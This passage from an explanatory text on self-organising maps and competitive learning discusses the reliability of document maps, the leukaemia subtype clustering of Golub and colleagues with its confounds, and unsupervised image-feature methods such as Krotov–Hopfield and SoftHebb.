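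The grid can also suggest relationships that are not there. On a flat surface, at most four regions can all share a border with one another. If the data contain five equally different groups, some pairs must touch while at least one pair does not. A reader may infer that the touching groups are more closely related, although their positions only reflect how the groups happened to fit on the grid. Trappenberg and colleagues doubted that simple two-dimensional maps could represent much more complex data, and stacked several maps so that the later ones worked on inputs that the earlier ones had simplified.

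Retraining a map can help to separate real neighbours from accidental ones. In a test that De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen proposed in 2002, the analyst draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, trains a map on each, and counts how often two given items land on the same unit or on neighbouring units. The test uses pairs because a retrained map may come out rotated or reflected, which changes the items' positions but keeps the same items next to each other.

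The count needs a baseline, since two items can be neighbours by chance. On a grid of 8 by 8 units, a unit that is not on the edge and its eight neighbours make up 9 of the 64 units. If items fell on the grid at random, a pair would therefore be neighbours in about 14% of maps, or usually between 7 and 21 maps out of 100. A pair that is together in 80 maps is reliably close and a pair that is together in none is reliably apart, but 15 is consistent with random placement.

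This applies the recurrence test from the first section to pairs of items. A pair may pass the test merely because of how the researchers described the two items. Ritter and Kohonen's table has no line for stripes, so the horse and the zebra have identical attributes and would stay together in nearly every retraining.

### From sixteen animals to millions of documents

To put documents on a map, researchers usually count how often each word appears in each document and use those counts as the input. Documents with similar vocabularies then appear near each other. *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013) lists bioinformatics and the management of massive text databases among the method's most extensive uses.

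The largest of these maps came from WEBSOM, a system that Kohonen's group in Helsinki built for browsing document collections. It placed nearly seven million patent abstracts on a grid of about a million units. Using one input for every word in the vocabulary would have taken far too much computation, so the group multiplied each document's word counts by a fixed set of random numbers, which compressed them to 500 values while roughly preserving the distances between documents.

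This compression removes one way to read a map, which is to plot a single weight across the grid. Each weight in the animal map belongs to one attribute, such as feathers, but each of the 500 values in the patent map mixes many words, so a person can't interpret a plot of it. Readers have to rely on the documents that a unit wins and on keywords drawn from them.

### Do people find the maps readable?

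Hsinchun Chen and others at the University of Arizona tested document maps with people in the 1990s. In *A graphical, self-organizing approach to classifying electronic meeting output*, Orwig, Chen and Nunamaker (1997) used comments that people had typed during electronic brainstorming sessions. A group normally has to sort such comments slowly into a short list of topics before discussing them. The researchers compared the map's topics with those of a human expert and those of a Hopfield network, an older kind of neural network they had used for the same job.

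They scored the topics by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the topics the group agreed on that also appear on the map, and precision is the share of the map's topics that are on the agreed list. The map's recall equalled the expert's, but its precision was poor. This can happen when a map produces many topics. For instance, if the group agreed on 10 topics and a map had 30, of which 8 were on the list, its recall would be 80% but its precision only 27%. Someone without the list would not know which 22 topics to discard.

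The map can still save time as a first draft. In *Information visualization for collaborative computing*, Chen, Nunamaker and colleagues (1998) found that a prototype tool for the same task had recall comparable to a human facilitator's and took about a sixth of the time.

In *Verifying the Proximity and Size Hypothesis for Self-Organizing Maps*, Lin, Chen and Nunamaker (1999) examined two assumptions people make when reading such a map, that related topics are close together and that larger regions hold more documents. Human experts judged the groups of concepts, and the researchers concluded from the precision and recall scores that the map grouped concepts effectively. Larger regions tended to hold more documents, which supports using area as a rough guide to the number of documents, though Mehlig's result for one-dimensional maps is a reason not to treat the two as exactly proportional.

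These expert judgements test whether a grouping looks sensible to someone who can see it. Using the map to find something is harder. Chen, Houston and colleagues (1998), in *Internet Browsing and Searching*, compared a map of entertainment web pages with Yahoo!, then a directory that people had organised into categories by hand. Participants looked for a page that interested them using one tool, then tried to find the same page again using the other. *Modern Information Retrieval* (1999), a textbook by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, gives the scores.

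| Starting tool | Found an interesting page | Found the same page again with the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 11 of 15 | 8 of 11, using Yahoo! |
| Yahoo! | 14 of 16 | 2 of 14, using the map |

The first column of results shows little difference between the tools. With so few people, the gap between 11 of 15 and 14 of 16 could easily be due to chance. The second column shows a large difference. If both tools were equally good for finding a page again, a gap at least this large in Yahoo!'s favour would arise in only about one in 200 such experiments.

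Finding a page again is close to a test of prediction, because the participants knew what the page was about and had to work out from the labels which region of the map it would be in. Only one in seven succeeded. The first task was much easier because any interesting page would do, even one found by accident. Familiarity with Yahoo! may account for some of the gap, but the participants' complaints suggest that the map itself was hard to read. Many found its one-word labels misleading. They took a region called "BILL" to be about a person, when the word referred to money. Some wanted an alphabetical list so that they would not have to search the whole map for a theme.

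Chen and colleagues concluded that users could navigate the map to a page that interested them, but *Modern Information Retrieval* treats the same experiment as strong evidence against the map's navigability. The two conclusions concern different tasks. Chen and colleagues thought the map was better suited to casual browsing than to search, and some participants liked being able to jump between areas without backing up through a hierarchy.

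The labels may have caused part of the failure. A region can contain a coherent group of pages and still have a name that misleads people, and the experiment did not test the grouping and the name separately. The textbook also describes an earlier study in which people who were not experts found diagrams of document clusters much harder to use than lists of titles and topical words. This suggests that more text might help, but people would lose the quick overview that makes a map attractive.

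### Attaching logical concepts to the map

A label such as "bird" on a region of the map doesn't show exactly where the region ends. *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) replaces the label with a concept in a formal logic, so that a computer can check statements about the concept against the trained map.

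They begin with known members of a category and collect the units that win them. These units are the map's representation of the category. For a new input y and a category C, they use a measure of relative distance from earlier work by Gliozzi and Plunkett:

relative distance = (distance from y to the nearest unit of C) / (largest distance from a known member of C to its winner)

degree of membership = e^(−relative distance)

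Suppose a new animal is at a distance of 1 from the nearest bird unit, and the worst-fitting known bird is at a distance of 2 from its winner. The relative distance is 0.5 and the degree of membership is 0.61. If the worst-fitting bird were only 0.5 from its winner, the relative distance would be 2 and the degree 0.14. The formula thus gives a newcomer a higher degree of membership in a category whose known members fit loosely, and people also tend to accept newcomers more readily into such categories.

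Degrees of membership give a fuzzy interpretation, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the degree to which something is both a bird and a flyer is the smaller of its two degrees. To check the statement "birds fly", the computer calculates, for each animal, the larger of its degree as a flyer and 1 minus its degree as a bird. The lowest result over all the animals is the degree to which the statement is true. A hen with a degree of 0.9 as a bird and 0.3 as a flyer gives 0.3, so the statement can be true to a degree of at most 0.3.

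Giordano and colleagues also offer a reading that tolerates exceptions. They rank the members of a category by their distance from the category's units and treat the closest as typical. The computer can then check whether typical birds fly, and the hen is a counterexample only if it is among the most typical birds.

These methods improve on a loose reading of the map by turning it into a claim that can be shown to be false. However, a person still has to supply the categories, because the procedure can collect the bird units only once someone has labelled which training inputs are birds. The distance is also an odd measure of typicality. A penguin that had a unit to itself would be at a distance of zero from it, and so would count as a perfectly typical bird. This will happen more often as the designer provides more units.

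### Using a map to look inside another network

d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, used maps to examine networks that had been through supervised training. One network read biographies of painters and predicted whether a major museum displayed their work, with an accuracy of 72.6%. Nobody had trained it on nationality or artistic movement, and d'Aquin wanted to know whether its layers represented such concepts anyway.

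For every painter, d'Aquin recorded the responses of all the units in a layer and used them as one input to that layer's own map of 15 by 15 units. Counting how often each map unit won showed how the whole data set was distributed over the map, and repeating the count for French painters alone showed how that concept was distributed. If French painters were concentrated in one corner instead of spread out like everyone else, the layer's responses distinguished them from other painters.

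To measure the difference, d'Aquin chose relative entropy:

relative entropy = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the concept's painters that unit i wins, and qᵢ is the share of all painters that it wins. If the two shares are equal for every unit, the result is 0. If four units each win a quarter of all painters but two of them split the French painters equally, the result for the French painters is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

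To choose a measure, d'Aquin tested four on known classes. The network had learnt to predict whether painters had work in museums, so painters with and without such work should become easier to tell apart in its later layers. Only relative entropy rose consistently for both classes, from 0.039 to as much as 0.52. By this measure, the last layer before the output represented places and personal attributes, such as "painters from Florence" and "American women painters", more strongly than kinds of work, such as "landscape artists". D'Aquin suggests that the network relied on crude and possibly biased clues.

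The size of the groups makes these comparisons uncertain. There were 151 French painters and 225 map units, so at least 74 units could not win any of them. Even a random sample of 151 painters would look concentrated. If all the units won equally often, the sample's relative entropy would be about 0.8 on average, above the highest value for the museum classes. Smaller groups would score higher, and some of the artistic movements had little more than 20 painters. A fair test would compare each concept with random groups of the same size, but d'Aquin reports no such comparison. Following one concept from layer to layer is safer, since its number of painters stays the same.

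d'Aquin also applied the method to a larger network that estimated people's ages from photographs, with an average error of 6.44 years. Ethnicity had a higher relative entropy than gender on average, which d'Aquin took as a sign that it mattered more to the network's estimates, while acknowledging that the ethnic groups in the data might simply differ in age. An intervention could help to settle this. If removing the part of a layer's response that goes with ethnicity left the age estimates unchanged, the network would have been representing ethnicity without using it.

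The method can only look for concepts that somebody has already labelled. d'Aquin hopes that such maps will eventually reveal groups that a network has formed but nobody has named. A person would then have to work out what each group's members have in common.

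## Leukaemia types found from gene activity

Tumours that look alike under a microscope can respond very differently to the same treatment, so a single diagnosis may cover more than one disease. This gives cancer researchers a reason to look for groups that nobody has named. In *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999), Golub, Slonim and colleagues asked whether a self-organising map could find types of cancer from gene activity alone.

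They tried the method on two diseases that doctors could already tell apart, acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Both are fast-growing cancers of immature blood cells. ALL starts in cells that would normally become lymphocytes, and AML in cells that would normally become other kinds of blood cell. The two look very similar, and in 1999 no single test was enough for a diagnosis. The distinction matters because cure rates fall markedly when doctors treat one with the drugs meant for the other.

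### Thirty-eight patients and 6,817 genes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene shows how active the gene is. Golub and colleagues measured the RNA from 6,817 human genes with microarrays, chips covered with short pieces of DNA that bind to the RNA of particular genes. The first samples came from the bone marrow of 38 patients at diagnosis, 27 with ALL and 11 with AML.

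Before training the map, the researchers removed every gene whose activity varied less than fivefold across the samples. For example, they would remove a gene that ranged from 100 to 400 but keep one that ranged from 100 to 600. The filter did not use the diagnoses, but it affected which patients counted as similar, because patients were compared only on the remaining genes.

With so many genes and so few patients, people can find genes that seem to explain almost any division of the patients, even a meaningless one. The researchers scored each gene by the difference between its average activity in the two groups, divided by the sum of its standard deviations within them. For the real diagnoses, 709 genes that were more active in ALL scored above 0.30. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses at random among the patients, the median number of such genes was still 173.

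### Two units, then four

The first map had only two units, and the researchers compared the samples each unit won with the diagnoses:

| Unit | ALL samples | AML samples | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| A2 | 3 | 10 | 77% |

Across both units, 34 of the 38 samples have their unit's more common diagnosis, a purity of 89%. Calling every patient ALL would be right 71% of the time, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears. It is still very unlikely to be luck, because a random draw of 13 samples would include at least 10 of the 11 AML samples only about six times in a million.

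Golub and colleagues wrote that the procedure discovered the distinction "without previous knowledge of these classes". The map received no diagnoses, but the people who built it knew the classes. They included only patients with one of the two diseases and gave the map two units. The number of units had also determined which letters Rumelhart and Zipser's networks detected. The researchers could interpret the map's result immediately because every sample came with a diagnosis. Without the diagnoses, they would have had to interpret two lists of patients and thousands of gene measurements.

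The four-unit map is more impressive because it largely separated the two types of ALL, B-lineage and T-lineage, which doctors distinguish by the kind of lymphocyte the disease starts from. One unit won only AML samples, another won all eight T-lineage samples, and the remaining two won most of the 19 B-lineage samples. The researchers obtained the lineage data only after making the map, so those labels could not have influenced its settings. But the lineages were already established medical categories, so the researchers knew what to compare the groups with.

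### Testing the groups without the diagnoses

When a cancer's types are unknown, there are no diagnoses to check the groups against. Golub and colleagues reasoned that if the groups reflect real structure, a predictor trained on them should work on new samples. They treated A1 and A2 as if they were diagnoses and trained a separate program to tell them apart.

The program picks the genes that best separate the two groups and finds, for each gene, the midpoint between the group averages. In a new sample, each gene votes for the group on whose side of the midpoint its activity falls. The vote is larger if the activity is far from the midpoint and if the gene separates the groups well. The researchers then calculated

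prediction strength = (votes for the winner − votes for the loser) / (total votes)

A result of 8 votes to 2 gives a strength of 0.6. Below 0.3, the researchers called the sample uncertain.

They began with cross-validation, leaving out one sample, training a predictor on the other 37, using it to classify the missing one, and repeating this for every sample. A predictor with 20 genes agreed with the map on 34 samples, disagreed on one and was uncertain about three. It disagreed on the only AML sample in A1, which it assigned to A2. Two of the three uncertain samples were ALL samples in A2. Without using a diagnosis, the procedure had picked out three of the four samples that the map had grouped with the wrong disease.

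The researchers then applied the predictor to 34 new samples. These had no correct A1 or A2 labels to check against, so the researchers judged the predictor by the strength of its predictions. The median strength was 0.61, and 74% of the samples were above the threshold. For comparison, they divided the original patients at random 100 times and trained a predictor on each division. The map's groups gave a higher median strength than all 100 random divisions in cross-validation, and higher than 96 of them on the new samples.

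The four groups also did well in cross-validation, except that a predictor could not easily separate the two B-lineage groups, which the researchers suggested merging. The 34 new patients provided little test of the T-lineage group because only one of them had T-lineage leukaemia, according to *Gene Features Selection for Three-Class Disease Classification via Multiple Orthogonal Partial Least*.

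These tests are good evidence that the same A1 and A2 patterns of gene activity appear in other patients. They are weaker evidence that the patients fall into two separate types, because groups made by splitting a continuous range can also easily do better than random divisions. For example, if a researcher divided people into tall and short at the average height, a predictor could learn the division from arm and leg lengths and do well on new people, even though there is no gap between the two groups. A two-unit map could split a single continuous group of patients in a similar way.

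A reproducible group may also have no medical meaning. Golub and colleagues pointed out that a biopsy of a solid tumour contains some surrounding tissue, and that a map might group samples by the amount of that tissue. They described such classes as "real and reproducible" but of no biological or clinical interest. ALL and AML are medically meaningful because they need different treatment, and the evidence for that came from outside the map. The researchers also looked for gene activity that predicted whether chemotherapy would work in 15 adults with AML. They found no strong pattern, though 15 patients may have been too few to show one.

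In another case, doctors had diagnosed a patient with AML, but the cells looked unusual. A predictor trained on the diagnoses gave very low vote totals for both leukaemias, and further tests revealed a muscle tumour, so the doctors changed the treatment. A two-unit map would have grouped this patient with one of the leukaemias, because one unit always wins.

### Age, hospital and laboratory

The patients with ALL and AML differed in more than their disease. The notes to the study give the sources of the samples:

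| Source | First 38 samples | 34 new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Dana-Farber Cancer Institute | 27 children with ALL | 17 children with ALL |
| Cancer and Leukemia Group B | 11 adults with AML | 4 adults with AML |
| St. Jude Children's Research Hospital | none | 3 patients with ALL, 5 children with AML |
| Children's Cancer Group | none | 5 children with AML |

In the first 38 samples, disease, age and source coincide exactly. The samples in unit A1 are 96% ALL, but they are also 96% from children and 96% from Dana-Farber, so the unit's purity cannot show which of these it responds to. The prediction test has the same weakness, because 21 of the 34 new samples came from the same two sources.

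The ten new samples from children with AML are more informative. Golub and colleagues had also trained a 50-gene predictor directly on the diagnoses of the first 38 patients. It made strong predictions for 29 of the 34 new samples, and all 29 were correct. Since only five samples were uncertain, the predictor must have correctly classified at least five of the ten children's samples as AML. If it had relied mainly on age, it would have classified them as ALL.

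Later work supports this. *Quantitative comparison of microarray experiments with published leukemia related gene expression signatures* describes a study by van Delft and colleagues of 59 ALL and 18 AML samples, all from children. Golub's 50 genes still separated the two diseases, so the separation cannot be due only to a difference between children and adults. The distinction appeared in both studies even though van Delft's own list of useful genes shared only two with Golub's.

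This evidence shows that the two diseases differ in gene activity, but the source of the samples may still have made the map's groups more distinct. St. Jude prepared its samples by a very different method, and Golub and colleagues found that predictions for its samples were weaker on average. In *svapls*, Chakraborty, Datta and Datta (2013) examined all 72 samples and reported that they clustered by source. Their software removed this pattern, but such a correction may also remove differences between the diseases, because only St. Jude supplied samples of both, and it supplied just eight.

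Differences between laboratories can produce groups even when all the patients have the same disease. *Data-driven human transcriptomic modules determined by independent component analysis* examines another set of AML samples, which separate distinctly by the three participating centres. A map with three units might assign one unit to each centre, and a prediction test on new patients from the same centres would probably confirm the groups.

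### How many groups are stable?

Four years after the original study, Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, returned to the 38 samples with a test of how many groups they contain. Golub was one of the team. Their method leaves out a random fifth of the samples, groups the rest, and repeats this hundreds of times. For every pair of samples, it then calculates

consensus = (runs that put both in the same group) / (runs that include both)

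If 320 runs include both samples and 304 of them put the two in the same group, the pair's consensus is 0.95. When the groups are stable, nearly every pair has a consensus close to 0 or 1. The analyst repeats the procedure for two groups, three groups and so on, and chooses the largest number that still clearly improves stability.

The method can use any procedure for forming groups, but the number of groups it found depended on the procedure. It found five with hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar samples first and then joins the resulting groups, and four with a self-organising map. *A novel approach to the clustering of microarray data via nonparametric density* compares three more methods on all 72 samples: pdfCluster, which looks for regions where the data are dense; Mclust, which fits a statistical model to each group; and k-means.

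| Method | Samples | Groups | What the groups contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus with hierarchical clustering | 38 | 5 | AML; T-lineage ALL; three groups of B-lineage ALL |
| Consensus with a self-organising map | 38 | 4 | Two of the groups divide the B-lineage ALL |
| pdfCluster | 72 | 2 | Mostly ALL; mostly AML |
| Mclust | 72 | 4 | Two mostly B-lineage; one mixing B- and T-lineage; one mostly AML |
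| K-means | 72 | 3 | One mostly B-lineage; one mixing B- and T-lineage; one mostly AML |

All three analyses of the 72 samples found a group that was mostly AML, but they disagreed about how to divide ALL. Asking for three groups did not always produce the three established types. K-means put seven of the nine T-lineage samples with 15 B-lineage ones. When Monti and colleagues set the number of groups to three, hierarchical clustering recovered the types perfectly, but the self-organising map scored only 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average for random groups.

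Monti and colleagues thought the extra B-lineage groups might be biologically meaningful, since doctors already accepted that ALL has further subtypes. But their data were not a neutral test of this, because they had used the known diagnoses to select 999 genes. They did this deliberately, so that the known types would be the strongest pattern in the data and could serve as the right answer. In their example, breast, prostate and lung cancers would group by tissue, which would hide any pattern related to survival.

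The best number of groups thus depends partly on what someone wants to know. *Improving the sensitivity of sample clustering by leveraging gene co-expression networks* treats both two groups (ALL and AML) and three (AML and the two lineages of ALL) as biologically meaningful for these patients. The program that Getz, Levine and Domany describe in *Coupled Two-Way Clustering Analysis of Gene Microarray Data* searches for subsets of genes that divide the patients into stable groups, because many biological processes affect gene activity at once and the full set of genes mixes their effects.

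### How later researchers check discovered classes

A better test forms the groups again in patients whom the first grouping never included. *Computational cluster validation for microarray data analysis* describes one such test, called Clest. It splits the samples into two sets, finds groups in the first set and trains a predictor on them. It then groups the second set twice, once with the predictor and once from scratch, and measures how well the results agree. This is stricter than the 1999 cross-validation, in which each held-out sample had already helped to form the groups.

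Agreement still needs to be compared with a suitable baseline. *M3C*, a 2020 paper, applied Monti's method to simulated data that contained no groups. Stability kept rising as the number of groups increased, and the method chose ten, the largest number allowed. Researchers can correct for this by running the same analysis on artificial data without groups and checking whether the real data give more stable results. Unlike Golub's random divisions, this comparison also guards against mistaking a neatly divided continuous range for separate groups.

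Neither check can detect a laboratory effect that runs through the whole data set, so researchers have to guard against it when they collect the samples. *Comprehensive Analysis of MILE Gene Expression Data Set Advances Discovery of Leukaemia* describes a study of 3,334 patients by 11 laboratories on three continents. The organisers gave every laboratory the same equipment, chemicals and training, and compared the gene-activity results with standard diagnoses. The study tested for known types of leukaemia, but the same precautions would help in a search for new ones.

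Researchers test whether a new class matters medically by comparing it with data they did not use to form it, such as survival. In *Integrated genomic analysis identifies clinically relevant subtypes of renal clear cell carcinoma*, consensus clustering divided patients with a common kidney cancer into three groups, one of which had clearly worse survival. A doctor could use such a group to estimate a patient's prospects before anyone understood the biology behind it. To justify treating the group differently, researchers would also have to show that its members respond differently to treatment, as patients with ALL and AML do.

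## Image features learned by competing units

A unit that receives an image has one weight for each pixel, so people can view its weights as a picture. A picture is much easier to recognise than a list of gene measurements, but it also makes it easy to confuse three claims: that the weights look like something, that the units' responses help a program classify images, and that each unit stands for one concept. Any of these can be true without the others. Most of the researchers in this section displayed some weights and measured classification, but few tested what a single unit stands for.

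### Spiking units that learn whole digits

Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, trained competing units on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their units imitate nerve cells, which communicate in brief pulses called spikes. Every pixel sends spikes to every unit for 350 milliseconds, and brighter pixels send them faster. A unit that receives enough input in a short time spikes, shifts its weights towards the image and suppresses all the other units. Spiking also raises the unit's threshold, much as a win did in the 1985 letter experiments.

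Diehl and Cook displayed the weights of a network with 100 units as pictures, which showed prototypes of whole digits. They tried four versions of the learning rule and concluded that such prototypes appear largely regardless of the version.

The researchers used labels only after training. They froze the weights, presented the training images again, and labeled each unit with the digit to which it responded most strongly on average. To classify a new image, they averaged the responses of the units with each label and chose the label with the highest average.

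| Units | Average number of units per digit | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 82.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 87.0% |
| 1,600 | 160 | 91.9% |
| 6,400 | 640 | 95.0% |

With more units, each prototype covers a narrower range of handwriting. If every training image had its own unit, the network would in effect store the images and compare each new one with the most similar. Diehl and Cook therefore expected accuracy to level off at about 95–97%, which is what simple comparison with stored digits achieves.

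A spike from a "4" unit is good evidence that the image is a 4. In the largest network, roughly nine spikes in ten came from a unit with the right name. The network produced about 17 spikes per test image. When it classified an image correctly, about 16 came from units with the right name. When it made a mistake, about 3 came from those units and about 12 from units with other names.

The name is much less useful for predicting when the unit will respond. Each digit has about 640 units, and no more than about 16 of them can respond to any one image of a 4, so a typical "4" unit does not respond to at least 97% of 4s. A concept such as "a 4 with this slant and this thickness" might predict its responses better. Diehl and Cook tested the names only through the units' combined vote.

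About a quarter of the largest network's errors came from mistaking 4s for 9s and 7s for 9s or 2s. Diehl and Cook point out that a 7 written with a bar across the middle often differs from a 9 only by a gap between the bar and the top stroke. A prototype of a whole digit adds up the overlap across the entire image, so a small gap makes little difference to the response, even when it determines which digit a person sees.

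### Pushing a near winner away

In leaky learning, the losing units move slightly towards each input. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2019, did the opposite to one of the losers. For each image, their program ranks the units by response and applies

change in w = η g (x − r w)

where x is the image, w the unit's weights and r its response. The winner has g = 1 and moves towards the image. One lower-ranked unit, such as the second, has g = −Δ and moves away from it. Every other unit has g = 0 and stays put. For the digits, Δ was 0.4. The term r w keeps the weights from growing without limit. The researchers also calculated r in a way that gives large weights extra influence.

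The push can make weights negative. Suppose the lower-ranked unit has a weight of 0 on a pixel with a value of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a push of −0.4, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 0.5 = −0.02. Ink at that pixel then lowers the unit's response. Readers can't convert these weights into frequencies as they could in Rumelhart and Zipser's networks, because a weight also reflects images that the unit nearly won.

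Krotov and Hopfield trained 2,000 units and displayed the weights of 20 picked at random. Some resembled training digits, but one showed a slanted line and another a corner. One unit responded to both 4s and 5s, another responded to both 2s and 4s, and a third counted as evidence for a 7 and against a 0. The largest positive weight in the display was 0.585 and the most negative was −0.48, so the images show where ink should be absent almost as strongly as where it should be present.

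A unit that responds to both 2s and 4s would have low purity when scored against the digit labels, but a person might still be able to read it as detecting a stroke that the two digits share. The researchers described such units by eye and by the digits that activate them. They did not check whether these descriptions predict the units' responses to new images.

Krotov and Hopfield tested whether the features support a classifier. They froze the 2,000 units and used labels to train one further layer on their responses. This network misclassified 1.52% of the test digits, about the same as a network of equal size trained with labels in every layer. Diehl and Cook's network had a 5% error, but the features alone can't explain the difference. Diehl and Cook used labels only to assign a digit to each unit, whereas Krotov and Hopfield used them to train how much each unit should count towards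 each digit.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, their network classified 50.75% of images correctly, against 55.26% for the fully supervised one. Digits are centred and simple, so two examples of the same digit often overlap, whereas two photographs of cats may share hardly any pixels.

### Why several winners make parts possible

In a hypothetical set of images, the left half shows one of three shapes and the right half shows one of three others, which gives nine images. Each shape has its own input line, which is 1 when the shape is present, so every image switches on two of the six lines. The network has six units, and its error is the squared difference between the image and the picture that the winning units form.

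If only one unit can win, a unit that has learnt a single shape leaves out half of every image, so the error is 1. The average error falls to 1/3, the lowest possible with six units, if three units each learn one whole image and the other three each learn the average of two. People looking at pictures of what the units learnt would then see whole images in some and blends in others.

If two units can win and the network adds their weights, six units that have each learnt one shape reproduce all nine images perfectly. The number of units saved grows quickly with the number of shapes. With ten shapes on each side, 20 single-shape units can reproduce all 100 images perfectly, whereas a network with one winner would need 100 units.

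Allowing more winners does not produce this arrangement by itself. *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites* describes a version of Krotov and Hopfield's network with several winners, in which multiple units came to respond to the same feature. The researchers attributed this to every winner moving towards the whole input, even if another winner already accounts for part of it. In the toy example, a unit for a left-hand shape would also be pulled towards whatever is on the right, and nothing would stop two winners from becoming copies of each other.

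Zhou (2022), in *Activation Learning by Local Competitions*, gives a rule that avoids this. Each unit learns from what all the units together have failed to account for:

change in w = η y (x − combined picture)

Here y is the unit's response, and the combined picture is the sum of every unit's weights multiplied by its response. If one unit supplies the left shape and another the right, the combined picture matches the image and neither unit changes. But Zhou also shows that with more than one unit there are infinitely many stable sets of weights. In many of them, the units' weights would mix the shapes and match the image only when combined. A network therefore needs a further restriction for its units to learn the individual shapes, such as a limit on how many units can respond at once. The k-winner autoencoders that researchers apply to language models use this limit.

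The toy example only partly explains Krotov and Hopfield's strokes and corners. In Diehl and Cook's network, a few units could move towards the same image, yet they still learnt whole digits. In Krotov and Hopfield's, only one unit moved towards each image, although many responded during classification. Pushing units that nearly won away from the image probably helped produce the strokes and corners, since it tends to make the units' features differ. But the two networks also differ in size and in whether they use spikes, so comparing their features can't isolate the effect of the push.

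### How whitening leads k-means to edges

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, trained k-means on small square patches of photographs instead of whole images. The patches that worked best were 6 pixels wide, in photographs 32 pixels wide. A centre that covers so little of a photograph can't become a prototype of a cat or a truck, so by using patches, the researchers had already decided that k-means would learn parts rather than whole objects. The features k-means found in the patches depended on whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels before learning starts.

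Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The brightness they share then accounts for 95% of the variation, and the difference between them for only 5%. K-means uses squared distances, so it would group patches almost entirely by overall brightness, and an edge between the two pixels would have little effect. Whitening rescales the data so that the shared brightness and the difference contribute equally to the distances. Coates and colleagues had already subtracted each patch's average brightness, but gradual shading across a patch can also dominate the distances and obscure fine detail.

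On whitened patches, the centres became sharply localised edge detectors, much like the features that more complicated methods find. The researchers credited whitening with the change because the photographs and clustering method were the same as for the raw patches. *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* offers a mathematical explanation. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to separate data into the independent sources that produced it, which in natural photographs tend to look like edges. The paper shows that k-means can recover the same sources from whitened data if each source is inactive most of the time.

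The photographs contain both edges, where brightness changes sharply at the borders of objects, and gradual shading. The designers chose to make small, sharp differences count as much as large, smooth ones when they whitened the patches.

Coates and colleagues also changed how the network reports its features, while leaving the features alone. With hard coding, the nearest centre gives 1 and all the others give 0. With "triangle" coding, each centre gives

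response = max(0, average distance to all centres − distance to this centre)

If a patch is at distances of 2, 3, 5 and 6 from four centres, the average distance is 4. Triangle coding subtracts each distance from that average and replaces negative results with zero, which gives responses of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Hard coding gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which loses the information that the second centre was also close. With 1,600 centres, a classifier on CIFAR-10 reached 68.6% accuracy with hard coding and 77.9% with triangle coding. Both codings use the same displayed weights, so nobody could have predicted the gap of more than nine points by looking at them.

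More features helped too, and 4,000 centres raised the score to 79.6%, a record for CIFAR-10 at the time. The researchers concluded that whitening, the number of features and the spacing of the patches could matter as much as the learning method. Their experiments are strong evidence about what helps a classifier, but did not test whether a single centre stands for one concept.

### Soft winners in deeper layers

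An edge detector represents something much simpler than a concept such as "car". One way to get closer to such concepts is to feed the first layer's responses into a second competitive layer, and so on. This had rarely worked well for competitive networks, and extra layers often added nothing.

SoftHebb, a method from a Huawei laboratory in Zurich, replaces the single winner with shares of a win. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, calculate each unit's share y from its response u:

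y = e^(u/τ) / (sum of e^(u/τ) over all the units)

The number τ, called the temperature, sets how sharp the competition is. If three units respond with 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. At a temperature of 0.1, the first unit takes 0.88 and the third almost nothing. Each unit then learns in proportion to its share:

change in w = η y (x − u w)

Sharing a win in this way differs from combining parts. Moraitis and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one hidden cause, such as a digit, and that the designer knows the number of causes. A unit's share is the probability that its own cause produced the input. For the two-part images, the theory would allow for nine causes, and two shares of 0.5 would mean that the input was equally likely to be either of two images.

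Moraitis and colleagues also altered images of digits to fool the network. To make it mistake a 4 for a 0, they had to change the picture until it looked like a 0, whereas a conventionally trained network could be fooled while the image still looked like a 4. This suggests that the network as a whole relies on shapes that people see, though it does not show what any one unit has learnt.

Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, stacked up to five such layers. Each unit in the first layer applies the same weights to small patches all over the image. Each later layer has four times as many units as the one before and covers larger areas of the image. The researchers reversed the update for every unit except the strongest, a softer form of Krotov and Hopfield's push. They trained one layer at a time without labels, then used labels to train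 a simple classifier on the last layer's responses.

They compared the learnt features with several alternatives, including weights left at their random starting values. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten categories, with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Guessing would score 10% on either collection.

| How the units get their weights | CIFAR-10, one layer | STL-10, four layers |
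|---|---|---|
| Random, no learning | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| Single winner | 62.7% | 54.8% |
| SoftHebb | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| Supervised training of all layers | 72.4% | 74.5% |

On STL-10, SoftHebb scores 66 percentage points above chance, and a network with random weights scores 58 points above chance, because much of the accuracy comes from the network's layout and the classifier. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the learned features mean anything, unless it is reported alongside the score for random weights.

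The networks with a single winner learnt small striped patterns, which people readily recognise as edge detectors when the weights are displayed. Yet these weights were less useful to a classifier than random weights on both collections.

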